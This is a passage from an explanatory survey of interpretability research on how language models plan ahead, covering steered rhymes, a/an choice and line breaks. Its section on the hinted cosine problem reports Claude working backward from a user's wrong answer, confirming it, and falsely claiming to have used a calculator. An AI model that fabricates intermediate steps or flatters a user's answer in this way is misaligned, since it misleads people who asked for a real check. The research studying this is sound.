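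The researchers applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than the one in the 2025 experiment. The description generated from its activations at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of the verse. The details of such descriptions are unreliable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of one that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. The researchers therefore looked for recurring themes and tested them by intervening.

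They edited the description of the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The second copy turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and they used the difference between the two to steer the model. They added this difference to the model's activations at a single layer, only at the line break. When the added vector was at least half as large as the activation, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

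The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their edit did not give the model a fully coherent alternative plan.

A second test bears more directly on the original experiment. The researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with the vector rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to the original size, instead of adding a direction. This method does not use the transcoder's features or require choosing a steering strength. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, the replacement consistently made the model write "mouse". This is the best support so far for the 2025 result, although it comes from the same company and uses the same poem.

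The replacement did not change what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. The plan in that model may have its main effect at a different layer or be spread over several tokens. The rebuilt vector may also have been too inaccurate to represent the plan.

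## March 2025: an intermediate step worked out backward from a hinted answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the ending of the carrot couplet itself. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case in which the user supplied the ending, a claimed answer to a maths problem that the model could not solve. Claude wrote steps that led to this answer and appears to have worked out one of them backward from it.

### Three questions that lead to the same digit

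The problem was `floor(5*cos(23423))`, which means taking the cosine of 23423, multiplying it by 5 and rounding down to a whole number. The user added "I worked it out by hand and got 4, but want to be sure" and asked for brief step-by-step reasoning. Slightly shortened, Claude's steps were:

1. The cosine of 23423 lies between −1 and 1.
2. Multiplying it by 5 will give a number between −5 and 5.
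3. "Floor" means rounding down.
4. cos(23423) ≈ 0.8
5. 5 × cos(23423) ≈ 4
6. floor(4) = 4

Claude then gave the answer as 4, "confirming your calculation". A reader can easily check every step except the fourth, which requires a calculator that the model didn't have.

The researchers compared this reply with two others. For the first, they asked the same question without the user's answer. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator and that the cosine was −0.8939. It correctly multiplied this by 5 to get −4.4695 and rounded down to −5. For the second, they kept the user's claim of 4 but replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute. It wrote 0.8, multiplied by 5 and correctly confirmed the answer of 4.

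The first decimal digit is 8 in all three replies. Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for that digit in each one, and found three different routes to it:

- **Square root of 0.64.** Features for "64" and for taking a square root activate features for the fact that the square root of 64 is 8, and these promote "8".
- **Cosine without a hint.** The graph contains little beyond features for "0" and for numbers that begin with "0.". It has no sign of a calculation, so the model seems to have guessed.
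- **Cosine with the hint.** Features for the user's "4" and for dividing by 5 activate features for the fact that 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, and these promote "8".

In the hinted case, the features for "5" draw on two places in the text, the question and the model's own second step. Before it wrote a cosine, then, Claude had already written that it would multiply the cosine by 5. To end at 4, it needed a number *c* for which

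$$5c = 4, \qquad c = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

### Why one reply cannot settle the matter

The cosine in the hinted reply happens to be nearly right. An angle of 23,423 radians is 3,727 full turns plus about 5.568 radians, and its cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8 at one decimal place.

The final answer is nevertheless wrong. Five times 0.755 is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3. A model that had estimated the cosine from the angle and rounded it too early could have written exactly the same reply. (In degrees, the cosine would be 0.921 and the user's 4 would be correct, but Claude's reply without the hint treated the number as radians.)

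The digit 8 is also an unremarkable guess, since Claude wrote it without the hint too. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0, so the model could favour some digits without calculating anything. For about 41% of angles, the cosine is at least 0.8 in absolute value.

### Changing the user's answer

The researchers then changed only the answer that the user claimed to have found in each prompt. The value Claude wrote for the cosine of 23423 changed with it, even though the true value doesn't depend on what the user claims.

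| Answer claimed by the user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 23423 in Claude's reply | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Final answer to the cosine question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Square root of 0.64 in Claude's reply | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Final answer to the square-root question | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This is much stronger evidence than the original reply, because a real estimate of the cosine would not have changed with the hint. When the user claimed 3, which is the correct answer, Claude could have confirmed it with the true cosine, 0.755. Instead it wrote 0.6, which is less accurate than the 0.8 it wrote for the wrong hint. Someone who graded only final answers would have marked this reply correct.

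The exact values also suggest how Claude arrived at them. Because the last step rounds down, a whole range of cosines leads to any hinted answer *h*:

$$\frac{h}{5} \le c < \frac{h+1}{5}$$

For a hint of 3, Claude could have written 0.63 or 0.75 and still confirmed the user's answer. Each time, it wrote the lowest value that worked, which is the hint divided by 5, ignoring the rounding. This fits the division features in the graph.

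In the square-root question, wrong hints changed Claude's comments but not its result. It calculated 4, remarked that this differed from the user's answer, recalculated and got 4 again. When the hint was 2 or 3, it also wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect, although it was correct. Lindsey and colleagues call this behaviour bizarre. A chain of thought can apparently contain both a real calculation and a false remark about it.

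Changing the hint required no transcoder or steering, so the doubts about intervention strength in the rhyme experiments don't apply here. The result shows that the hint determined the cosine value the model gave, but not how the model computed that value.

### Suppressing parts of the calculation

To test the route in the graph, the researchers returned to the hint of 4 and stopped the reply just after "cos(23423) ≈ 0.", so that the model had to produce the next digit. Without intervention, it gave "8" a probability of 67% and "9" 13%. Either digit would lead to the user's answer, since five times 0.8 is 4 and five times 0.9 is 4.5, which rounds down to 4.

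They suppressed five groups of features, one at a time, by setting each to −5 times its original value. The groups represented "4", "5", dividing by 5, the fact that 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, and writing "8". Each time, features further along the route became less active and "8" was no longer the most likely digit. The most likely digit was now "4" in three of the tests, with probabilities between 80% and 97%, "3" in another, at 61%, and "9" in the last, at 45%.

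A cosine of 0.4 would give a final answer of 2, and 0.3 would give 1, so in four of the five tests the most likely digit no longer led to the answer the user had claimed. The "4" might appear so often because the model copied the user's number without dividing it, although the tests can't confirm this.

All five groups therefore contribute to the 0.8. As in the rhyme experiments, the changes in the model's output are better evidence than the changes in other features, and such strong interventions probably exaggerate how much each group normally contributes.

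### Faithful reasoning, bullshitting and motivated reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually produced the answer. By this standard, Lindsey and colleagues classify the square-root reply as faithful and both cosine replies as unfaithful, each for a different reason.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" calls the reply Claude gave without a hint "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without caring whether it is true. Claude produced a number for the cosine, along with a false claim that it had used a calculator.

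The paper calls the hinted reply "motivated reasoning" because the model tailored its steps to reach the answer the user had suggested. A different hint would have produced a different intermediate number, but the reply presented the number as a fact about the angle from which the answer followed.

When a model guesses, its answer will often differ from the user's, as −5 did, and the difference may prompt the user to check. When it works backward from the user's answer, its own will match whether the user is right or wrong, so Claude's confirmation gave this user no new evidence, even though they had asked for a check.

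Both labels come from descriptions of human behaviour and could suggest more than the experiment found. The graph shows that the cosine value the model gave depended on the hint, but not that the model had a motive for agreeing with the user. The absence of a visible calculation doesn't establish an attitude toward the truth either. The model's claim to have used a calculator is false on any interpretation, because it had no access to one.

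An explanation can also be unfaithful when the answer is correct and nobody has suggested it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the sum of 36 and 59, and it replied 95. Asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. According to the attribution graph, it had estimated the size of the sum on one path, worked out the last digit on another, and combined the two. The researchers suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic through a separate process. An inaccurate account of a calculation therefore does not by itself show that a model worked backward.

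### Gaps in the evidence

Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial. They chose a calculation the model could not do, put the answer next to it and asked for a short response. They make no claim about how often Claude works backward in ordinary use. Larger studies of hinted answers, which began in 2023, address that question by counting how often a model follows a hint without mentioning it.

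The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find. A division by 5 is easier to recognise in a graph if you already suspect that the model divided the hint by 5. Someone auditing an unfamiliar response would have no such guess and might not know which token to examine. The researchers had not extended the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Anthropic estimates that understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

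The graphs may also omit some of the computation. This matters most for the reply without a hint, where the conclusion that Claude guessed depends on finding no calculation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a calculation their method missed. The conclusion about the hinted replies is more secure, because a hidden estimate of the cosine would not explain why the value Claude wrote changed with each hint.

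The graphs take attention as given, so they also don't show why the model used the hint. The researchers describe the same problem with multiple-choice questions, where they can see that a model attends to option B but not how it decided that B was correct. In the hinted case, they suggest that features related to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, may be involved.

Any explanation also has to account for the square-root question, where the user made the same claim in the same words but Claude did its own calculation. The model may use a hint when it has no other way to get a number, but two questions are too few to establish that. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that explains attention in terms of features and adds this information to attribution graphs. Such a method could help find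 what directs the model to the hint.

### Endpoints from the model and from the user

Lindsey and colleagues treat the cosine reply and the carrot couplet as examples of working backward from a goal. In both, the ending influences what the model writes before it. In the couplet, "rabbit" affects the choice of "like", and in the cosine reply, the user's suggested answer of 4 determines the intermediate value of 0.8.

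When Claude began the second line of the couplet, "rabbit" existed only in its activations. In the cosine problem, Claude didn't have to hold the hinted answer, 4, this way, because it remained in the prompt and attention could retrieve it at any point. The cosine reply is therefore weaker evidence that a model can form a plan and carry it forward.

The hinted answer is clearer evidence of the backward step than the couplet is. Anyone can check the division that leads from 4 to 0.8, but the connection between "like" and "rabbit" becomes visible only under intervention. The researchers could also change the endpoint by editing one digit of the prompt, whereas in the couplet they had to alter the model's activations.

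The cosine reply also has a simpler explanation, without planning. By the fourth step, the text contained an unknown number, an instruction to multiply it by 5 and a claimed result of 4. These form an equation, and the graph includes features for solving equations. Claude may have solved for the unknown as it would in an algebra exercise, without representing the 4 as something it was going to write two lines later. The experiments don't distinguish this from a plan to end at 4, because both would produce the same cosine for every hint.

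The reply would mislead the user equally in either case. The steps of a calculation are supposed to be evidence for its result, but Claude derived the crucial step from the result. A poet who picks a rhyme first and then writes a line to reach it does nothing wrong, because nobody reads the line as evidence for its last word.

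## August 2025 to April 2026: a stricter definition, and the choice between "a" and "an"

The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku did not show how often language models plan, or how large a model must be to plan. Researchers outside Anthropic could study these questions only with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 2025 Anthropic released an open-source library for building attribution graphs of such models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe the library in *Circuit-Tracer*.

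To go beyond single examples, researchers also needed a rule for deciding whether a model had planned a word. Two groups each proposed one, and the stricter rule led to experiments on a much smaller case than a poem, the choice between "a" and "an" before a noun the model has not yet written.

### A rule that software can apply

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, designed a rule for checking any text a model writes. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to rebuild a set of activations from features instead of imitating a computation. Each feature has a direction, the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activations. A feature that is active early in a line counts as planning a later word, say "rabbit", if it meets two conditions:

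- Future-token encoding: the feature's direction promotes "rabbit" more than almost any other token in the vocabulary.
- Precursor influence: subtracting a multiple of that direction at the early position changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to "rabbit", and removes "rabbit" from the text.

If a feature promotes "rabbit" but affects the text only at the position just before that word, the model is improvising. The researchers set aside cases where the later token was already in the prompt or where steering produced nonsense, because those cases don't show clearly whether the model was planning or improvising.

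They applied the rule to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. With 16,384 features per layer, a 100-token text has more than 40 million combinations of feature and position, so they first isolated the 20,000 to 30,000 that mattered most for the next token. They then steered related features in groups of about 50.

Given the carrot couplet, the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions anywhere in the line. The features behind "habit" included one group for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last position, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma had probably improvised. The line fits that reading, because "crunchy" suits a carrot but doesn't prepare for "habit". Still, this is one poem in one small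 model, and the autoencoders may have lacked a feature for any word Gemma had planned.

### Planned and improvised code

Nainani and colleagues then examined 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-trained model could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and reached no verdict on the other 36. Gemma sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it did each.

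In one exercise, Gemma had to write a function that sorts a list of school subjects and marks by the second value in each pair. It wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from 0, so the "1" near the end selects the second value. When Gemma was about to write the comma after `marks`, a feature that promotes "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made Gemma close the bracket instead, so the function sorted by the wrong value and failed its tests.

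In another exercise, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. It began with `digits.sort()`, and a feature promoting "sort" was active before it wrote `digits`. With that feature suppressed, the model wrote a loop that returned only the largest single digit.

In the sorting example, the feature that promotes "1" might represent the prompt's request for "the second value" rather than a plan to write "1". Suppressing it would then remove part of the task, and the code would change whether or not the model had planned ahead. The rule also accepts any change in the intermediate tokens, even if the original tokens did nothing to prepare for the later one. Maar and colleagues' requirement that the intermediate words make the planned word more likely would exclude such cases.

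The researchers also compared this model with the base version, which has learned only to continue text. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In some failures, it planned but chose badly. When it had to compute a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), features for two different continuations were active, and one continuation led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for that continuation, the model wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction training improves the choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan. However, there were only 13 planned exercises, and the gap may partly reflect that they were harder.

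### The words before the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen require the early words to suit the later one. By their definition, a model that has read *n* tokens is planning if it has a representation of a specific token or concept *t* that

1. causes it to write *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* > 1, and
2. causes it to write a context that licenses *t*, which means words that *t* can properly follow.

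The first condition is forward planning and the second is backward planning. Because *k* must be greater than 1, ordinary next-token prediction doesn't count. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of "Austin" could meet the first condition but would probably fail the second, because the model doesn't need it to choose "is". *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an abstract from NeurIPS 2025, already contains this definition.

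Meeting this definition is much harder than training a successful probe. To demonstrate this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, in which a probe predicted the animal that would appear in a story. Their probe worked about as well on Llama 3 8B as the probe in the original study had. They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other.

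If those activations had determined the animal, the first story should have switched to the second story's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model the researchers tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The model could still have read information about the animal from earlier positions, which the researchers did not alter. But the activations the probe read were not enough to control the choice.

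The stories also required little backward planning. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many other animals. A better test needed a word whose correct form depends on the word after it.

### "An" before "accountant"

The form of the English indefinite article depends on the word that follows it. A natural way to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" is with "an accountant", which requires a model to write "an" before "accountant". If it chose the noun only after the article, it would have no basis for choosing "an" over "a" and would do best to write "a", which is far more common.

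Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". They placed a completed example before each description, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", so that the model would continue with an article. They tested Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, at sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

The paper also includes a task in which the model must choose between "is" and "are". A typical problem has two cats, one of which goes away, and the model has to continue from "Now, there". The correct verb depends on the number that follows it. In the table, recall is how often the model chose a word when that word was required.

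| Size of Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | none, always "a" | almost none |
| 4B | partial | just below chance |
| 8B | partial, higher than 4B | all |
| 14B | above 80% | all |

Every model did well on the more common "a" and "are", but this is weak evidence of planning, because a model that always wrote the common form would do just as well.

The smaller models usually had the information they needed. When given the correct article, even the smallest often continued with the expected noun. In the counting task, small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the answer but did not use it in time to choose the verb. After a wrong verb, the 14B model instead often changed the number to agree with it.

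### Suppressing and boosting the planned noun

Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs for these examples. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had written the article. They activated other features that raised the probability of "an". As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for the planned word seemed to represent the word in general, not only when the model was about to write it.

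To test the graphs on every example, the researchers had software pick out the planning features. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded strongly to texts that contained it. They then intervened in two ways:

- In examples that a model got right, they set its planning features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only in cases that called for "an".
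- In examples that a model got wrong, they multiplied its planning features by five. This greatly raised the probability of "an" where it was correct and had almost no effect on "a".

The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default. A model needs to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead, but it can write "a" without having chosen "biologist". The experiment therefore shows planning only in the minority of cases that require "an".

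As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Setting these to zero sometimes made the models' choices worse, but multiplying them by five didn't make the choices better. The successful boost is therefore better evidence than the suppression, since disrupting a network can easily make it worse but rarely makes it choose the right article.

Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. When these models wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an". They seem to have part of the mechanism but often fail to activate it strongly enough. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to improve their predictions. Training on finished text adds to the problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan identified, because it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have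 missed it.

### Could the noun favour "an" by itself?

The results might have an explanation without a planning mechanism. If the vector for "accountant" happened to resemble the one that makes the model output "an", that resemblance would be enough to favour "an" once other features had raised the probability of articles in general.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but froze all the others at their original values. The planning features could then affect the output only directly, not through features for "an". Suppressing the planning features now did much less harm, and boosting them worsened the choice as often as it improved it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, as the graphs indicated.

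In another test, the researchers boosted the same features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. This supports the view that the noun's features do not promote an article by themselves. The models' use of the planned noun is also evidence for the first condition of the definition. The main experiments measured only the article, not whether the model later wrote the noun.

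### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A critic could also argue that the model treats "an accountant" as one word made of several tokens. Writing "an" would then begin that word, like writing the first syllable of "accountant", and would not require planning a later word.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", because the model has to subtract to find the number and "is 1" is not a name for anything. Their interventions gave similar results on this task. Features for "1" activated features that promote "is". Suppressing the "1" features generally lowered the probability of the correct verb, and boosting them raised it. Again, the effects appeared only with the less common form. Features for planned numbers were mostly limited to 1, 2 and 3, possibly because the transcoders had missed the others.

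The counting task avoids the objection about long words but is open to another. To choose "is", a model needs the fact that one dog remains, even if it is going to write "there is a dog left". The feature for "1" might therefore represent the situation as well as the coming word. The link to a particular word is stronger in the profession task, because "an" depends on the sound of "accountant", and a synonym such as "bookkeeper" would need "a".

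### Other languages and other small models

The result extended only partly to other languages. In Spanish, the article depends on the noun's gender, so a model has to anticipate "pulpo" (octopus) to write "el" rather than "la". Recall of "la" never exceeded 60% in the models Hanna and Ameisen tested. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

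In Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles well, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The researchers took ten sentences and replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The measure word changed to suit the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, more often in larger models. The intervention kept about half its effect when they blocked indirect effects. The meaning of some nouns may therefore favour the right measure word directly, an explanation the researchers had excluded for "an".

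*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) later found a similar mechanism in three models with one to three billion parameters, although Hanna and Ameisen's results might suggest that models this small would fail. Kim and Lee used Wikipedia passages in which the model correctly predicted both the article ("a" or "an") and the word after it. They trained a linear map on the activations just before the article to predict what the model would output one token later. The word that followed the article was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time.

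Kim and Lee also looked for a representation of the coming word's sound. In each model's token vectors, they found a direction that separates words that begin with a vowel sound from those that begin with a consonant sound. They fitted it on ordinary words such as "apple" and "banana", and it correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where the first letter is misleading. They then used the linear map to find the matching direction at the position before the article. Moving the activations along this direction switched the model's article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, it did so in 86%.

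The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Kim and Lee kept only correct predictions, so they showed how small models choose an article when they succeed, but not how often they succeed. Ordinary passages may also give more clues to the article than a one-line definition does.

Their steering result also has a weakness. Steering worked only in the last layers, where the activations already contain the article the model is about to write. A map trained to predict the word after the article could learn to rely on the article itself, since "an" nearly always precedes a vowel sound. Steering might then have pushed the model toward "an" directly, without changing any prediction of the noun. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computation.

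### A planned word that doesn't fit on the line

A planned word can also affect the layout of a text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as an old email or a scanned court ruling. The model receives only a sequence of tokens and cannot see when a line is full, so it has to keep count of the characters on the line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

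In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and full stop. The model gave a line break a probability of 79%. According to the attribution graph, a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching end of the line together activated a third feature, which responds when the next word would run past the limit. It promotes a line break and lowers the probability of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when the next word will just fit.

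If *i* characters remain and the next word has length *j*, the word fits when

$$j \le i$$

The model represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at distinguishing places that needed a line break from those that didn't. Part of the error came from using the actual next word in place of the one the model expected.

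As with "an accountant", the model anticipates a word, writes something else first because of that word, and then writes the word. But "aluminum" is also what the model would have written next if there had been room, so the plan could be an ordinary next-token prediction that the line break delays by one token. Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's estimate of the remaining space and found that the probability of a line break changed with it. The causal evidence for the role of the planned word is weaker, and rests mainly on the attribution graph and the arrangement of the two quantities. They did not work out how the model handles words that take several tokens.

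### Couplets in Qwen-3

In all these cases, the planned word comes right after the token it influences. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen returned to rhyming couplets. They had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models they tested could not have memorised the couplets. Each model then wrote a second line, and the researchers checked the rhyme with a pronunciation dictionary. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

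One of the successful couplets from the 14B model reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The attribution graph for "laid" shows a different process from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan for its ending.
2. About halfway through, features for being near the end of a line of verse become active.
3. These direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme with "stayed" are active.
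4. Attention copies the rhyme into the second line, where it eventually leads the model to write "laid".
5. Features for the end of a line then lead the model to stop.

The model therefore retrieves the rhyme shortly before it has to write the rhyming word. It doesn't need to choose "laid" at the line break, because it can still get the sound of "stayed" from the end of the first line.

The researchers checked the steps by intervening on couplets that had rhymed. When they boosted the features for being near the end of a line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Some wrote one rhyme after another, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, but their lines stayed fluent.

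They also identified the five attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) whose attention to the first line depended most on those features. Blocking only these heads' attention to the first line made the models rhyme much less often, though suppressing the features had a larger effect. This is stronger evidence that the models look back at the first line when they rhyme than the graph alone, which treats attention as fixed.

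### A new rhyme without a new lead-in

Even so, a model could use the rhyme sound to prepare the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding strong features for a different rhyme from another couplet. The 14B model then ended its line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is a fair success rate given that it rhymes only 60% of the time without intervention.

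They count this as forward planning, which seems generous by their own definition, because the features represent a sound that dozens of words share rather than a specific word.

The intervention also changed the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and steered lines, then had the model complete each while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the new words did suit the rhyme, the model should have reached it more easily from the steered line.

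The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line. When the researchers stopped steering and gave the model the steered line, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the line without making it lead toward the new ending, so Hanna and Ameisen found no strong backward planning.

The test may be too demanding for a rhyme sound. "A lone white" leads up to "rabbit", but it is hard to think of words that lead up to every word ending in "-ayed" and to no others. The researchers' method also missed many rhyme features. Maar and colleagues, who steered a wider range of open models, reached the opposite conclusion about backward planning.

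### Short phrases that lead to "night"

In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific rhyme word that were active before the model wrote it. These features often appeared when the word needed a short lead-in. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night".

The researchers also tested these features outside poetry, in the openings of simple children's stories. The model originally continued one story with "She saw a cat and started to follow it". When the researchers boosted the "say night" feature, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night" instead. Boosting a feature for "dream" produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". In both cases the model added words that fit the target and would have been out of place in the original sentence.

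Such successes were rare. The researchers counted an output as a success only if it contained the target word, made sense up to that point, and had changed its earlier wording to prepare for the word. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model met all three requirements in only about 10% of its outputs. If the steering was too strong, a model could insert the word where it made no sense or write only that word.

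## January 2026: rhymes and answers steered in 23 open models

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models could switch to a new rhyme without writing a line that led up to it. But Maar and colleagues steered rhymes in a much wider range of models and found successful backward planning in all of them. In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, they call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" present in models with as few as one billion parameters. Both groups tested the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen-3, so the choice of models cannot fully explain why they disagree.

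### The average difference between two rhymes

The 23 models come from four families: Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen-3. They have between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Base and instruction-trained versions of a model count separately, so there are 12 underlying models.

The researchers chose ten rhyme families, which are sets of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each family, or 1,050 in total. They used 85 lines per family to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They replaced lines when too many in a family ended in the same word, because vectors from a more balanced set worked better.

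To steer a model from rhyme family $R_1$ to $R_2$, they calculated

$$s_{R_1 \to R_2} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{R_2} - \bar{x}_{R_1})$$

where $\bar{x}_R$ is the average activation vector at one layer and one token position over the training lines for family *R*. They added *s* to the residual stream at that layer and position, and the model wrote the second line without further intervention. The position was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and position where steering had the largest effect, which favours high success rates.

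Steering strength is less of a concern here than in the transcoder experiments. A factor of 1 shifts the activations by the average difference between lines with the two rhymes. Maar and colleagues report that this often works, and that 1.5 or 2 gives a more consistent effect. The steered activations are therefore probably close to those a real first line with the new rhyme would produce.

The method is also cheap. Training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest model takes days on an expensive processor, whereas a vector from a few pairs of example lines could steer the most capable models here. Computing for all the experiments cost $600 to $800, according to the project's page on Manifund, a platform that funds research and charitable projects. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author, wrote there that the result would not be groundbreaking, but that using very simple techniques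 to reproduce a finding from very elaborate ones was useful.

### Steering toward a new rhyme

The models wrote a second line for each test line 50 times, which gave 1,000 couplets per rhyme family. They wrote another 1,000 for each of 20 pairs of families while the researchers steered them from one rhyme to the other. Without steering, larger models generally rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-trained models did better than their base versions.

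When steered toward a new rhyme, most models produced it about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The exceptions were among the models that rhymed worst, such as the base version of Gemma 3 1B. Steering that only disrupted the models would not have produced the intended rhyme, so the result is good evidence of forward planning as Maar and colleagues define it.

The words in a rhyme family often ended in different tokens, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the vector only swaps one final token for another. Depending on the model family, 51% to 72% of the rhyming words were single tokens. Longer words often ended differently too: Gemma 2 splits "flair" into "fla" and "ir" but "glare" into "g" and "lare". The results hardly changed when the researchers kept only test lines whose last word was a single token in every model.

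The effect also appears without averaging. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers steered with the difference between two sparse-autoencoder features, one for words that rhyme with "deep" and one for words that rhyme with "night". Given a first line that ended in "weep", the model switched to rhyming with "night" in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

Making a model end on a particular word was much harder. The researchers tried to steer Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B between "light" and "night" after a first line ending in "tight" that allowed either. Steering changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 50 in the larger one. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only as models grow, but the trend is tentative because the test used one first line and only a handful of example couplets were suitable for calculating the vector. Still, the weaker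 effect suggests that the end of the first line carries more information about the rhyme sound than about a particular word.

### Refilling the last word

To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether a second line leads to its rhyme even when the model can no longer see the first line. One couplet from Gemma 2 9B begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test has three steps:

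1. Delete the first line, so that nothing in the text calls for a rhyme with "brick".
2. Delete "trick" from the end of the second line.
3. Have the model continue "And stood for years, enduring every" and check whether the next word belongs to the same rhyme family as "brick".

The researchers call this regeneration. If the model chose the earlier words to suit the rhyme, the intended rhyme family should return more often than by chance. To estimate chance, they measured how often each of the other nine families appeared when the model refilled lines it had not written for that rhyme.

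The intended rhyme returned more often than chance in every model. In steered lines, the refilled word belonged to the new rhyme family about as often as it belonged to the original family in unsteered lines. This held both across models and, in Gemma 3 27B, for individual rhyme families. The steered words before the ending therefore suited the new rhyme about as well as the original words had suited the original one.

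The unsteered result could arise without backward planning. Many rhyming words are also related in meaning, such as "night", "light" and "bright". A first line that ends in "night" will often be about darkness, so the second line may mention the moon or the stars. The model could then refill the gap with "light" because of the topic, even if the rhyme did not influence the words before it.

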